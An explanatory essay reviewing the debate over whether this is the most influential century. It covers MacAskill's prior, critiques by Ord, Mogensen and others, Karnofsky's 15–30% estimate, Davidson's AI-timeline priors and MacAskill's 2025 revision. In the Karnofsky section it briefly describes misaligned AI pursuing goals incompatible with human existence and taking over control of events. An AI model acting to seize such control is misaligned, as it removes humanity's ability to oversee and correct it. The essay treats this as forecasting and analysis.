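Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event is 1 in 2,001. Ord thought this low chance counted against the rule's prior without quite ruling it out. The problem is less severe with the Jeffreys prior, which gives about 1 in 80, or if history is divided into periods that each contain as many lives as the coming century. Humanity has then been through only about 19 periods, and Laplace's rule gives a 5% chance of reaching the present without the event.

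The admission weakens another of Ord's arguments. He had said that anyone unsure which prior to use should mix them, and that even a modest weight on his would leave a substantial probability. A participant in the discussion asked whether 2,000 uneventful centuries should not greatly reduce the weight on priors like his. Ord accepted that this would lessen or even eliminate the effect. For example, someone might begin with equal confidence in Laplace's rule and in a view on which a decisive event was never likely this early. A quiet past was almost certain on the second view but had only a 5% chance under Laplace's rule, counting in lives. Their confidence in Laplace's rule should therefore fall from 50% to slightly less than 5%, and the 5% chance it gives to the coming century would then add only about 0.2% to their overall estimate.

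Lock-in was plausibly impossible before modern technology, in which case the earlier centuries without it are not evidence against it. But then the count of centuries should start recently, and the starting probability depends largely on the start date chosen.

Others in the discussion compared the priors with what has happened so far. MacAskill's method would have made it very unlikely that humanity would develop farming and travel to the Moon within its first million years, while priors like Ord's would have made it very unlikely that these things would take so long. One participant distinguished "firsts" from "mosts". The first year with someone called Steve should come fairly early in history, but the year with the most Steves need not. Lock-in is a first, while being the most influential period is a most, though a period with many firsts might also be unusually influential.

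### A mixture of simple priors

One commenter, uneasy with both priors, proposed averaging over many simple patterns of influence over time, such as an even spread, a steady rise or fall, or a single peak, and giving the simplest the most weight. Knowing only that the future was big and how many people each generation contained, the commenter would give a 20% chance that the most influential moment was in the past, a 1% chance that it would come in the next ten centuries, and the rest to later times. The commenter then considered that people can influence only what comes after them, which favours early people, and raised the figures to more than 50% for the past and 2% for the next ten centuries.

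If the 2% is spread evenly, each of the ten centuries gets 0.2%. Excluding past centuries, which an altruist today can't fund, roughly doubles the figure to 0.4%. Both numbers fall within MacAskill's range of 0.1% to 1%, and they apply to nearly the same claim because the commenter also assumed a big future. But the commenter needed much less evidence to reach them.

The high probability for the past has some support. Another commenter mentioned research suggesting that the human population may once have fallen to about 2,000. If so, each of those people might have affected whether the species survived, though they would not have known it. A third commenter argued that influence may decline over time, which would make this century more influential than any still to come, though not the most influential ever. This commenter put the probability of that weaker claim at certainly more than 1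 in 100,000 and arguably more than 5%. According to *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote to his later chapter that other priors might favour the hinge hypothesis more.

### Small populations and earlier lock-in

Shulman's points about population and earlier lock-in also affect the prior. MacAskill had listed settling other solar systems and other galaxies as possible future hinges. Shulman replied that a civilisation spread over many galaxies might have billions of times as many people as one just beginning to leave the solar system. If lock-in is about equally likely in both periods, a unit of resources would have far less influence in the later one.

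An early lock-in also prevents later ones. If extinction or a permanent lock-in happened about once every thousand years on average, the world would almost certainly reach a permanent state within a million years, and people living after that could not change it. A distant century can be the hinge only if neither happens before it, so its expected influence is low, even if it would be very influential in that case. Shulman thought the probability of lock-in should rise as technology makes it possible and then fall as the chance grows that it has already happened.

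MacAskill objected that populations do not always grow. If a catastrophe left only a few million people to rebuild civilisation, each of them might have great influence, and it could be worth saving resources for them. Shulman replied that he was comparing expected influence, not ruling out particular scenarios. The chance that a lottery ticket will win does not make it a good investment. A disaster on that scale would probably also destroy the savings.

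Both arguments favour early centuries in general. They would favour the 17th century over the 21st if people then had been able to lock anything in and had known enough to try. They single out the present only if lock-in is just now becoming possible, or if this is one of the first centuries in which anybody is deliberately trying to affect the very long-run future. Another commenter made the point about deliberate effort and considered it a good reason to rank this century above all later ones. Whether lock-in is becoming possible depends on technology, and so on when AI makes it feasible.

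### The argument from accelerating growth

Another comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* challenged MacAskill's reading of history's long trends. The commenter criticized the argument for expecting little to happen in the next hundred years because a century is a tiny part of human history. The commenter thought this reasoning had a very bad record for periods long enough for a lot of economic growth.

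Over human history, output has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and its growth rate has risen by three or four. If the growth rate rose by one more order of magnitude, output would grow by nine orders of magnitude in a century, more than in all of history so far. If the growth rate instead stayed roughly the same, output would grow far more over the next century than it ever has without a significant acceleration.

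The commenter then tried a more conservative model, in which long periods of steady growth alternate with sudden revolutions. There have been two such revolutions: the agricultural, about 10,000 years ago, and the industrial, between about 1600 and 1900. Each made growth more than ten times as fast, and output grew by about two orders of magnitude between them. At 2.3% a year, the economy would grow by another order of magnitude within a century. The commenter concluded that the chance of another revolution in that time is "certainly >10%".

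That figure cannot be precise because it rests on two events, and historians' estimates of premodern output are uncertain. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, its author, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that the economic history of the past ten thousand years seemed too complex for a model with one variable and a few stable parameters. Another participant replied that simple models can still improve forecasts, because people who focus on the details of a case often neglect the broader pattern. Karnofsky wrote in *A note on historical economic growth* that if history turned out to be a series of separate growth modes instead of one long acceleration, his conclusions would still look about right, though he thought the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker.

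The estimate of more than 10% is for another economic revolution within a century. That is close to a forecast that transformative AI will arrive, and it isn't direct evidence about whether anyone could use the revolution to shape the long-run future. But it shows that long-term trends can be a reason to expect a very unusual century.

### How surprising it is to be early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that MacAskill had misidentified what is surprising about our situation. If a tenth of all the people who have lived so far are alive today, and trillions of trillions will follow, then finding oneself among the first 100 billion people is extremely surprising. If this century is the most influential, being alive in it is only ten times as surprising as being that early. Shlegeris concluded that anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that we live in the most influential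 century should demand nearly as much for the claim that we are among the first 100 billion people.

We do seem to be early. Shlegeris thought that if this is too improbable to accept, we should conclude that humanity has no long future, that we live in a simulation, or that we are badly confused in some other way. None of these conclusions implies that people who really do live early have little influence. He thought it plausible, before looking at the evidence, that they would have a great deal, because one disaster could wipe out a small population on one planet but could not reach every part of a civilisation spread across space. The time of perils view is another reason to expect early people to have great influence.

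Shlegeris also worked out what MacAskill's original assumptions implied about extinction. For civilisation to have a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, with the same extinction risk every century, that risk must be about 1 in a billion. Shlegeris thought nuclear war alone might carry a 0.1% risk. Someone who believes this century is typical should therefore conclude that humanity will probably not last much longer than a thousand centuries. We know more about present dangers than about how long civilisation will last, so it makes little sense to infer the dangers from a guess about its lifespan. After MacAskill revised his argument to assume a long future, Shlegeris accepted that this objection no longer applied.

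The argument from surprise also counts against saving. If money can grow for thousands of years, the first people able to invest it have an extraordinary opportunity that nearly everyone else will lack. Someone who finds it hard to believe that we could be so important should also find it hard to believe that we would have this opportunity.

Shlegeris's argument works best against dismissing the hinge hypothesis on the basis of a tiny prior. It gives no reason to favor this century over the next few, which will also be early in history.

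### Averaging over short and long futures

William Kiely, whose criticism led MacAskill to correct his prior, also proposed a replacement. For each possible length of the future, he would give every remaining century an equal chance of being the most influential, then weight the results by how likely each length is. If civilisation ends this century, this century's chance is 1. If it lasts for one more, the chance is 1/2, and so on. With a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the probability for this century is about 4.65%. With a 10% risk this century and then 999 safe centuries, it is about 10.09%.

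But another commenter pointed out that a century can rank first merely because nothing follows it. If the people living in it cannot prevent the end, they have little influence of the kind that matters to an altruist.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) makes a similar criticism of MacAskill's later chapter. MacAskill's version of the hypothesis requires an astronomical future population, whereas Parfit's hinge was a time when survival was in doubt. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity was not about to die out, and preventing extinction would not be urgent. Mogensen thinks this either distorts the question or changes the subject.

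He suggests replacing the claim that the future population will be astronomical with the claim that its *expected* size is. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely can accept the second claim, because a modest chance of an enormous future is enough to make the expected size enormous. But the prior then has to change as well. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, including those alive now, in millions. For a known population, the self-sampling assumption gives you a chance of 1/*N* of being among the million most influential. When *N* is uncertain, you average these chances:

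probability = the sum, over every possible *n*, of (1/*n*) × the probability that *N* = *n*

This is the expected value of 1/*N*, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone contributes 10% × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. MacAskill's figure was 1 in a million trillion, so the correction makes the prior more than ten trillion times as high.

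A prior of 1 in 77,000 is still low, and raising it to 10% would take a Bayes factor of about 8,600. Kiely's method gave a prior above 10% from the same 10% chance of extinction because Kiely was ranking centuries, while Mogensen was ranking people. Even in humanity's last generation, only one person in 7,700 would be among the top million. Mogensen's argument refutes the calculation that produced the most extreme priors, but it does not show that a randomly chosen person today has a good chance of being in the top million.

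Mogensen also considers whether MacAskill could restore a low prior by including people who lived in the past. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen answers that people deciding whether to spend or save need to compare themselves only with people alive now or later. MacAskill also believes that we are more influential than anyone in the past, so he can hardly treat past people as serious candidates for the most influential.

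Vasco Grilo applied Mogensen's correction to the whole century in *Prior probability of this being the most important century*. Grilo's prior is the expected share of all "effective computation" that takes place this century. This means computation that makes a difference to anyone's welfare, whether in a brain or in an AI system. He treats every order of magnitude for this share as equally likely, from a minimum *a* up to 1. When *a* is very small, the expected share is approximately:

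1 / ln(1/*a*)

He assumes that the future could hold 10^54 lives and that this century holds 10^10. This century's share of lives is then at least 1 in 10^44, which gives a prior of just under 1%. The mistaken method, which divides by the expected size of the future, would have given 1 in 10^18 even with a much smaller estimate of 10^28 future lives.

About nine-tenths of Grilo's 1% comes from short futures, in which this century contains at least a tenth of all the computation there will ever be. Almost none of the 1% remains if one considers only enormous futures, as MacAskill does. Grilo also does not argue that the hinge hypothesis is likely. In *Will the vast majority of technological progress happen in the longterm future?*, he suggests that most technological progress may come long after the first superintelligent AI, because most of the thinking will happen then. This would weaken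 the argument that the hinge must fall in the present period of fast growth.

A commenter raised a similar objection to Ord's prior, pointing out that it gives a high probability of great influence only because the future may be short. Ord answered by comparing it with an argument by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, which gives you a 10% chance of being in the first tenth of all people, a 1% chance of being in the first hundredth, and so on. Under this rule, a future ten times as large is a tenth as likely, so futures of every size contribute equally to the expected population, which is infinite. Ord concluded that preventing extinction would still be worthwhile, even though a very large future is improbable. He warned that the result might be brittle, since the expected population would not be very high if one were certain that no more than 10^100 people could ever live.

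### What counts as influence

Mogensen also criticises MacAskill's argument that influence has grown with knowledge and will keep growing. The argument implies that we are more influential than everyone who lived before us, a claim that should have a very low prior by MacAskill's own reasoning. MacAskill mostly compares the present with particular dates in the past and says little about whether, for example, people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1300, so he has not established a long upward trend.

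It is odd that later people should have more influence than earlier ones, since whatever later people achieve depends partly on what earlier people did. Mogensen thinks MacAskill can avoid this problem only through his technical definition of influence, which leaves out the good people can do by investing. If people in 1600 affected the future mainly by shaping the abilities and opportunities of those who came later, that might count as investment and so be left out.

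MacAskill does not say clearly where direct spending ends and investment begins. He counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but his discussion of past opportunities for direct influence includes changing lasting values through religious institutions, which looks like a similar activity. He does not say whether investment includes spending money on recruitment or helping existing altruists become more powerful. One could define investment as anything done for the sake of the distant future, but for a longtermist this would cover nearly everything worth doing. It would then follow trivially that longtermists should invest, but MacAskill treats that as an open question.

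The definition also leaves unclear whose beliefs determine the expected good. MacAskill says that the probabilities should be our own. But someone in 1600 might have had an option that we can see would have done enormous good, even if they didn't know it. Mistaken moral beliefs likewise make people less likely to choose the best option without making that option any less good. Mogensen suggests making the definition consistent by imagining that past people tried to do as much good as possible through direct spending. We would use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and ours to judge how much good it would have done.

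Even with this repair, a rise in influence may not help decide when to spend. Suppose that a unit of resources spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 today, and that a unit invested would also have done 1 unit of good then and 100 today. Influence in MacAskill's sense has risen a hundredfold, but direct spending and investment are equally good at both dates, so the trend gives no reason to save. The decision depends on the difference between the two options at each date, and MacAskill does not compare past periods in that way.

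Mogensen gives no probability of his own. He thinks the writers MacAskill criticises are even less clear about what they mean by importance, and that the debate needs better definitions first.

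## Karnofsky's estimate of 15 to 30 percent

Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *The "most important century" blog post series*, put the chance that this is the most important century at 15–30%. He argued that AI could speed up science and technology so much that a deeply unfamiliar future would come sooner than most people imagine. He forecast when transformative AI would arrive and estimated how likely it was to end human control of events, and only then considered whether a low prior should change his answer. MacAskill and his critics mostly argued about the prior before the evidence.

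### The chain of probabilities

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". That is looser than a comparison with the industrial revolution, but he has a demanding example in mind, which he calls PASTA (a process for automating scientific and technological advancement). It means AI systems that can automate essentially everything people do to advance science and technology. He gives transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He then adds two conditional probabilities:

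- If it arrives this century, there is at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them will soon stop being the main force in world events. The world might instead be run by "digital people", who are minds like ours existing as software, or by misaligned AI, which pursues goals incompatible with human existence.
- If that happens, there is at least a 50% chance that whatever takes over will be able to create a stable civilisation across the galaxy, lasting billions of years.

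He does not write out the multiplication, but it gives:

2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or about 33%

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%

Karnofsky's 30% is his probability that this is the most important century for humanity, and his 15% is his probability that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. Both figures are rounded down. They answer different questions, so the range is not a margin of error around a single estimate. The forecasts for 2036 and 2060 affect how urgent the matter is but are not used in the multiplication.

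The last two inputs are minimums, so the products are too. If both inputs were 80%, the results would be 53% and 43%. Karnofsky gives no upper limits, so a reader cannot tell how far above 30% his credence might be.

The last input also covers only the ability to create a lasting civilisation. *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* gives at least a 25% chance that this is the most important century for the whole galaxy if something like PASTA arrives this century, which is the product of Karnofsky's two 50% steps. But the galactic claim requires enough values to become locked in this century, and a civilisation able to lock them in might choose not to. His calculation has no separate probability for that choice.

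### Support for the first input

The AI forecasts rest largely on "biological anchors", a method that Ajeya Cotra developed at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it. Karnofsky's *"Most Important Century" Series* uses her projection that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once. By 2100, she projected, they could afford as many computations as all the animals in history have performed, which might be enough to repeat the work of natural selection.

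Karnofsky acknowledges that the method assumes developers would build AI by brute-force trial and error and that computing power is the only serious obstacle. He thinks both assumptions are probably wrong, so he uses the method to rule out extreme views rather than to identify a year. He could sympathise with anyone who put the probability by 2100 between one-third and 90%. AI forecasts have changed since then, which affects this first input but not the other two.

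Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects, he would express that as a probability of 60–65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because he agrees that such a striking claim carries some burden of proof.

### Support for the two later inputs

The argument for the second input is that fully automated research would produce an explosion of new technology, and that people would then lose their central place to digital minds or to AI. Karnofsky considers the first claim the weakest point in the series. Even if AI could do 99% of the work of research, the last 1% might delay the rest. For instance, AI systems might design experiments but have to wait for people to run them or for regulators to approve them. He replies that it might be enough for AI to automate the development of better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots,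 and space probes, rather than the whole economy, since each would help produce more of the others. He admits he has not shown in detail how this could happen without bottlenecks.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls his case for the third input, lock-in, "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. He argues that advanced technology could remove most of what has stopped rulers from keeping power for ever, including old age and death. A government that controlled the computers on which digital people ran could watch everything they did and reset their world whenever something important changed. Even if most societies rejected lock-in, they could still choose it at any later time, and a society that chose it for only a few years might never be able to go back.

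Competition between societies is harder to remove. The blog Overcoming Bias objected that rival powers would keep attacking and outdoing one another, so the world would keep changing. Karnofsky gives three reasons why this competition might stop. Whoever develops PASTA first might gain a technological lead of several centuries within months, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He also argues that even endless competition could have a predictable result, a galaxy full of the most productive and aggressive beings.

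He adds that this century could be decisive even if nothing becomes locked in. If lock-in, predictable competition and a truly open future are equally likely, and this century determines which of them we get, then establishing the open future would still be the most important development of all, since either of the others could have happened instead. This extends his claim well beyond lock-in, but it depends on the outcome being settled permanently this century, and an open future could still be closed in a later one.

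*AGI and Lock-in* later supplied some of the missing technical argument. It concludes that lasting control is probably feasible, which makes the third input more plausible but does not establish the figure of 50%. Neither of the last two numbers comes from a model or a record of past cases, yet together they reduce the estimate from two-thirds to one-sixth.

### The answer to the low prior

Karnofsky says he used to hesitate mainly because of an argument close to MacAskill's. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and about 5 million years, depending on how one defines them. If the future is as long as the past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior for any one of them is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as he thinks it might, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

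He answers by changing the question from which century ranks first to when a galaxy-wide civilisation will begin. It seems reasonable to him to expect a launch within the next 100,000 years, which is 1,000 centuries. Alternatively, one might give a 10% chance to a launch within the next 10,000 years, which is 100 centuries:

1 / 1,000 = 1 in 1,000 per century

10% / 100 = 1 in 1,000 per century

Karnofsky's figures are about 100 times higher than this base rate, and evidence about AI has to justify the difference. The base rate is for launching a civilisation, so it should be compared with his lower figure. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6 takes a Bayes factor of about 200. In his 2019 calculation, MacAskill allowed a factor of at most 100, which would raise 1 in 1,000 to about 9%. If both men started from 1 in 1,000, their estimates would be much closer than their published figures suggest.

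The first version of the base rate treats a launch as practically certain. Elsewhere in the series, Karnofsky gives a probability of more than 50% that humanity and its descendants will never spread through the galaxy, for reasons such as extinction, technical impossibility or a lack of interest. That would cut the first version to less than 1 in 2,000. The second version, with its 10% chance, does not have this problem. The claim about this century is also a strong one given that probability, because a 1-in-6 chance of a galactic civilisation starting now is more than a third of the less than 50% chance that one ever arises.

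Before looking closely at AI, Karnofsky also gives reasons to think that this century is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in the rest of history combined, and the first programmable electronic computers are less than a century old. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that he never uses these facts to argue that a fast-growing century is more likely to produce transformative AI. He also doesn't show how much they should raise the probability.

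Others asked why growth is not already speeding up if AI is about to transform the economy. Karnofsky cites a projection of the long-run trend in which growth becomes explosive between 2043 and 2065, although its author warned readers to interpret it loosely. One commenter objected that annual growth fell from about 6% in 1965 to about 3%, even though the economy doubled three times, and could find no earlier slowdown like it. Karnofsky answered that economic trends alone would give him perhaps a 5–10% chance of a growth explosion this century. His higher figure comes from the evidence about AI.

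Karnofsky distrusts very general arguments against this being the most important century. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, he argues, and we should be suspicious of any reasoning that would reliably convince them that they don't. This is a fair objection to refusing to look at the evidence. It is a weaker objection to a low prior, because a rule that is wrong for people in one century and right for everyone else is a good rule for someone who doesn't know which century they are in.

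### A forecast from past failures

Much of the gap would close if transformative AI had a substantial probability before anyone examined the state of the technology. Karnofsky relies here on another Open Philanthropy report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021). Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually taken to have begun. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much computing power the field has used, and that it has not yet succeeded. The person then forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

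He starts with Laplace's rule, the one Ord used. With 64 years of failure behind it, the field would have about a 20% chance of success in the next 16 years. But the rule also implies that the founders had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never go that well. Davidson therefore lets the user choose the probability of success in the first year. If that is 1 in *N*, and *n* years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is, in his preferred version:

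*m* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice is 300, which gives 16 / 379, or 4.2%, for 2021 to 2036.

To choose *N*, he compares AGI with other kinds of project. He lists 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries, which took scientific fields a median of 75 years to achieve. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in any given year. Developments that transform work and society are rarer. He considers all these comparisons fairly weak and settles on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

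Calendar years may be the wrong unit, since the field now does far more research each year than it did in 1960. Counting researchers' working years raises the central figure for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting growth in computing power raises it to 15%. Davidson combines the three measures, sets aside an initial 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and gives more weight to the versions that are less surprised by the failure so far. The results are:

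| AGI arrives by | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 is less than a third of Karnofsky's two-thirds chance of transformative AI by then. Using it in his calculation would lower his 15 to 30% estimate to 5 to 10%. He concludes that the evidence about AI does not have an enormous burden of proof to meet. He also notes that the 20% is for AGI, and that transformative AI might arrive without it.

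The report is most useful against the argument that AI must be far off because researchers have tried for decades and failed. A few decades of failure are weak evidence about a project that might take one century or ten. Starting the count in 5000 BC lowers the 4.2% only to 2.7%, provided that years of faster economic growth are given more weight. The probability is very low only for someone who believed, before research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

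Davidson's method cannot show how close AGI is, because he deliberately leaves out everything about what AI systems can do. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, even if AI had improved enormously in the meantime. One commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the report, called the method useless because research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability of success. Davidson answers that the trials are only a way of generating a reasonable spread of dates, and that the choice of inputs matters more than the model. This addresses the objection to the mathematics, but the inputs are still largely matters of judgement.

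Davidson's criticism of Laplace's rule also applies to Ord's prior for lock-in, which likewise begins with a 50% chance in the first period. The work left Davidson with less trust in priors that appeal to simplicity or symmetry. He recommends comparing a project with other real ones instead, but there are no other cases to compare with lock-in.

### What Karnofsky means by important

Karnofsky's first meaning of "most important" applies only to humans as they are now. The most important century for chimpanzees may have been an earlier one, perhaps when humans began to emerge, and the most important century for whatever replaces us may come later. A person in a digital civilisation in 2080 might reasonably call their own decade the most important, if a decade then brings as much change as a century does now.

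Karnofsky considers the objection that earlier generations also shaped the world that will follow humans. He replies that their effects on it were chaotic and unpredictable, and that people closer to the transition have a better chance of steering it. His reply resembles MacAskill's requirement that influential people know enough to turn resources into expected good.

In other respects the two propositions differ greatly. MacAskill compares us with everyone who will ever live, while Karnofsky's first meaning leaves out the digital people and AI systems of the future, who might have much more influence than we do. It is also compatible with civilisation ending entirely this century, which would make MacAskill's 2022 hypothesis false. Karnofsky's 30% and MacAskill's 0.1–1% are therefore not estimates of the same thing. Karnofsky's second meaning is closer to MacAskill's proposition, because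 it covers all intelligent life in the galaxy, but it does not measure how much good a unit of resources can do.

Karnofsky doubts that money can do much at present. He writes that there is "no easy translation right now" between money and better odds, and that even a trillion dollars would not solve the main problems. He ends the series with a "call to vigilance" and advises people to prepare to act when the time comes. In MacAskill's terms, some of that preparation would count as investment. A person could accept Karnofsky's whole argument and still think that the best time to spend is years away, though probably not centuries.

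Karnofsky allows that the title may be literally false, but he kept it because he wanted a wake-up call. When a commenter suggested claiming only that AI will be extremely important, he answered that "extraordinarily important century" would not convey how strong his claim was. He thought "most important" would give most readers a more accurate impression and still had a decent chance of being literally true. He considered that chance much lower than the chance of transformative AI itself.

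### The complaint that importance has no definition

The forum critic quoted above thought this left nothing definite to argue with. To show that one century is more important than another, we need either a quantity to compare or a test that a century can pass, stated without reference to the facts of this one. Karnofsky's first meaning defines the most important century partly by the transition he expects this century to bring. The critic compared this to calling 4 the most important number because it equals 2 + 2. A vague claim also attracts people who would reject many of its precise versions, and readers can reinterpret it to fit whichever argument they have just found convincing.

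The critic's example was Karnofsky's remark that, "in the scheme of things", his view is the same as one on which humanity spreads through the galaxy in 100,000 years. The two dates are less than a pixel apart on a chart of the galaxy's history, but a claim about which century matters most depends on the thousand centuries between them.

A defender of Karnofsky's claim could drop the word "important", as one commenter on *Why this isn't the most important century* proposed. The commenter restated the claim as, in effect, the time of perils view, but admitted that predicting safety for trillions of years takes a leap. That view is also narrower than Karnofsky's claim, since the transition he describes could end in a lasting dictatorship as easily as in safety.

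The steps in Karnofsky's own argument provide a better restatement: transformative AI arrives by 2100, humans soon stop being the main force in events, and their successors can build a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. People could argue about borderline cases, but all three are claims about what will happen, and assigning them probabilities doesn't require a measure of importance. The critic's objection therefore doesn't undermine the one-third and the one-sixth as probability estimates for those events. It does count against using them as probabilities that this century is the most important, because the argument doesn't compare this century with others.

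## Upward revisions as AI timelines shortened

By February 2025, MacAskill had moved a long way towards the view he criticised in 2019. When Robert Wiblin asked him about his earlier article in an interview for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had changed his view of AI timelines. In January 2020, he had considered it "quite unlikely" that AI would arrive soon, but he now took "really quite seriously" the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He took even more seriously the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities rise very quickly and rapid technological change soon follows. He put no number on either possibility, but he had reorganised his career around them, helping to found Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI.

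### What changed his mind

MacAskill described his earlier scepticism as outside-view reasoning. He started from a low prior, and because technology had advanced at a stable rate for a century, he saw little reason to expect a sudden acceleration.

After publishing the article, MacAskill informally tracked whether outside-view or inside-view reasoning made better predictions. In one of his examples, the early spread of COVID-19, people who took the exponential growth in infections seriously could see in January and February 2020 that it would soon change how the world operated, while people who expected long-standing trends to continue could not. He also credited inside-view reasoners with good predictions about when a vaccine would be ready, the growth of solar power, and the progress of AI as developers used more computing power. Some of them bet money on their views and earned far more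 than the market. He wished he had done the comparison formally. His tally covers people in his own intellectual circle, and he mentions none of their failures.

He also thought the evidence about AI was far better than when he wrote the article. By 2025, AI models were doing fairly well on standard tests of machine learning research. He considers this the crucial ability, because AI systems that have it could take over the work of improving AI. Researchers had also documented very fast growth in the computing power that developers use and in the efficiency of their algorithms.

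The growth of investment in AI also impressed MacAskill. AI is going from a tiny fraction of the world economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. If spending rose from 1% of the economy to 10%, another tenfold increase would take up all of it. He therefore expects more progress towards AGI in the next five to ten years than in any other decade.

He volunteered that many superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, do not share his current views. They tend to reason from the outside view, as he used to. Their disagreement is awkward for him because he appeals to track records, although a good record on other questions may not carry over to AI.

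### Which parts of the 2019 argument this answers

The success of inside-view predictions could weaken the suspicion that people who believe the hinge hypothesis have simply reasoned badly. In MacAskill's earlier illustration, a 1% chance of unsound thinking meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the hypothesis by mistake. If a good record reduced the 1% to 0.1%, the chance of a mistake would fall to 1 in 10,000. That is still ten times his original prior of 1 in 100,000, so greater trust in inside-view thinking cannot make the hypothesis likely unless the prior also rises.

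Better evidence about AI answers his complaint that the case for the hypothesis consisted of informal arguments about the future, because researchers can now measure part of what those arguments predicted. These measurements also help distinguish the present from past false alarms, since a Lutheran who expected the end of the world in 1520 could not measure how close it was. But benchmarks only measure how near AI systems are to doing research. They don't show whether anyone can steer what follows, or whether we know how to shape the distant future any better than the first farmers did.

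MacAskill used to object that whatever makes this century unusual would be almost as true of the next few centuries. The argument from investment addresses this objection, because a rise in investment that can happen only once singles out the next decade, at least as a time when AGI is more likely to arrive. It also implies that if AGI does not arrive during the rise, progress will probably slow and the chance of AGI in any later year will be lower.

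An intelligence explosion would weaken the objection further, because events that might have been spread over several centuries could all happen in this one. In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider AI that drives at least a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this figure was deliberately low and that many centuries' worth was possible. In 2019, he had counted the settlement of other solar systems among the possible hinges of the future. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, he writes that it could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion.

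### What it leaves standing

MacAskill has not said what should replace his prior. In the 2025 interview, he summarises the argument that we could have lived at any time, but he does not say where it goes wrong. He also does not adopt Ord's prior or any other alternative his critics proposed. If he still started from 1 in 100,000, he would need far stronger evidence than he thought he had in 2019. He seems to have stopped relying on priors of this kind because another way of reasoning has produced better predictions. That is a sensible response to evidence about methods, but it leaves the dispute over the prior unsettled. Nobody can check a prior for the most influential century against results, the way they can check a forecast about vaccines.

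MacAskill accepts a weaker form of the inductive argument, that later people will know more and so have more influence. He compares humanity to a child of seven or twelve who has to decide how its entire life will go. His best guess is still that people would make better decisions if they could wait, but he now calls this "quite nonobvious" and says that researchers have neglected the question. In the meantime, someone might seize power, or AI might damage people's ability to reason. People today think about the distant future mainly in moral terms, but very rich people might come to want distant resources as status symbols, as he thinks billionaires already want money.

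He also admits that he has "no clue what that good society looks like" when he considers how humans could live alongside trillions of AI systems. Such ignorance would limit anyone's influence now. He hopes to avoid the problem by aiming for what he calls "viatopia", a state of society that is not ideal itself but is likely to lead to something close to the best possible future. This requires less knowledge than designing a utopia, but someone still has to recognise which states are likely to lead to such a future, and in 2025 he had not yet worked out what viatopia would involve.

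Two of MacAskill's remarks suggest that earlier people had more influence than the inductive argument implies. In 2012 and 2013, he attended seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and thought they were too speculative to have much effect. He now says he was wrong, because the ideas became enormously influential. This supports Shulman's point that the first people in a field have the best opportunities. MacAskill also finds it plausible that the American founders permanently shaped the future, in a direction they would have preferred, by writing liberal values into the US Constitution. This would require the United States to win the race to superintelligence and AI systems to enforce institutions based on those values. A longtermist in 1787 could not have foreseen any of this, so the founders might have had an enormous effect without being influential in MacAskill's sense.

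In the interview, MacAskill only briefly mentions the idea that we live in a simulation, as an example of an unsettling claim that superintelligent AI might one day find extremely good arguments for.

### No new probability for the hinge hypothesis

MacAskill has revised his view upwards, but he has not published a new probability that this is the most influential century to replace his 0.1–1%, either in the 2025 interview or in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He came closest to endorsing the hypothesis when discussing who should hold AI companies to account. He said that if you give significant credence to his picture of the future, the leading AI companies are among the most important organisations in the world. Wiblin added, "That will ever exist," and MacAskill repeated the words in agreement.

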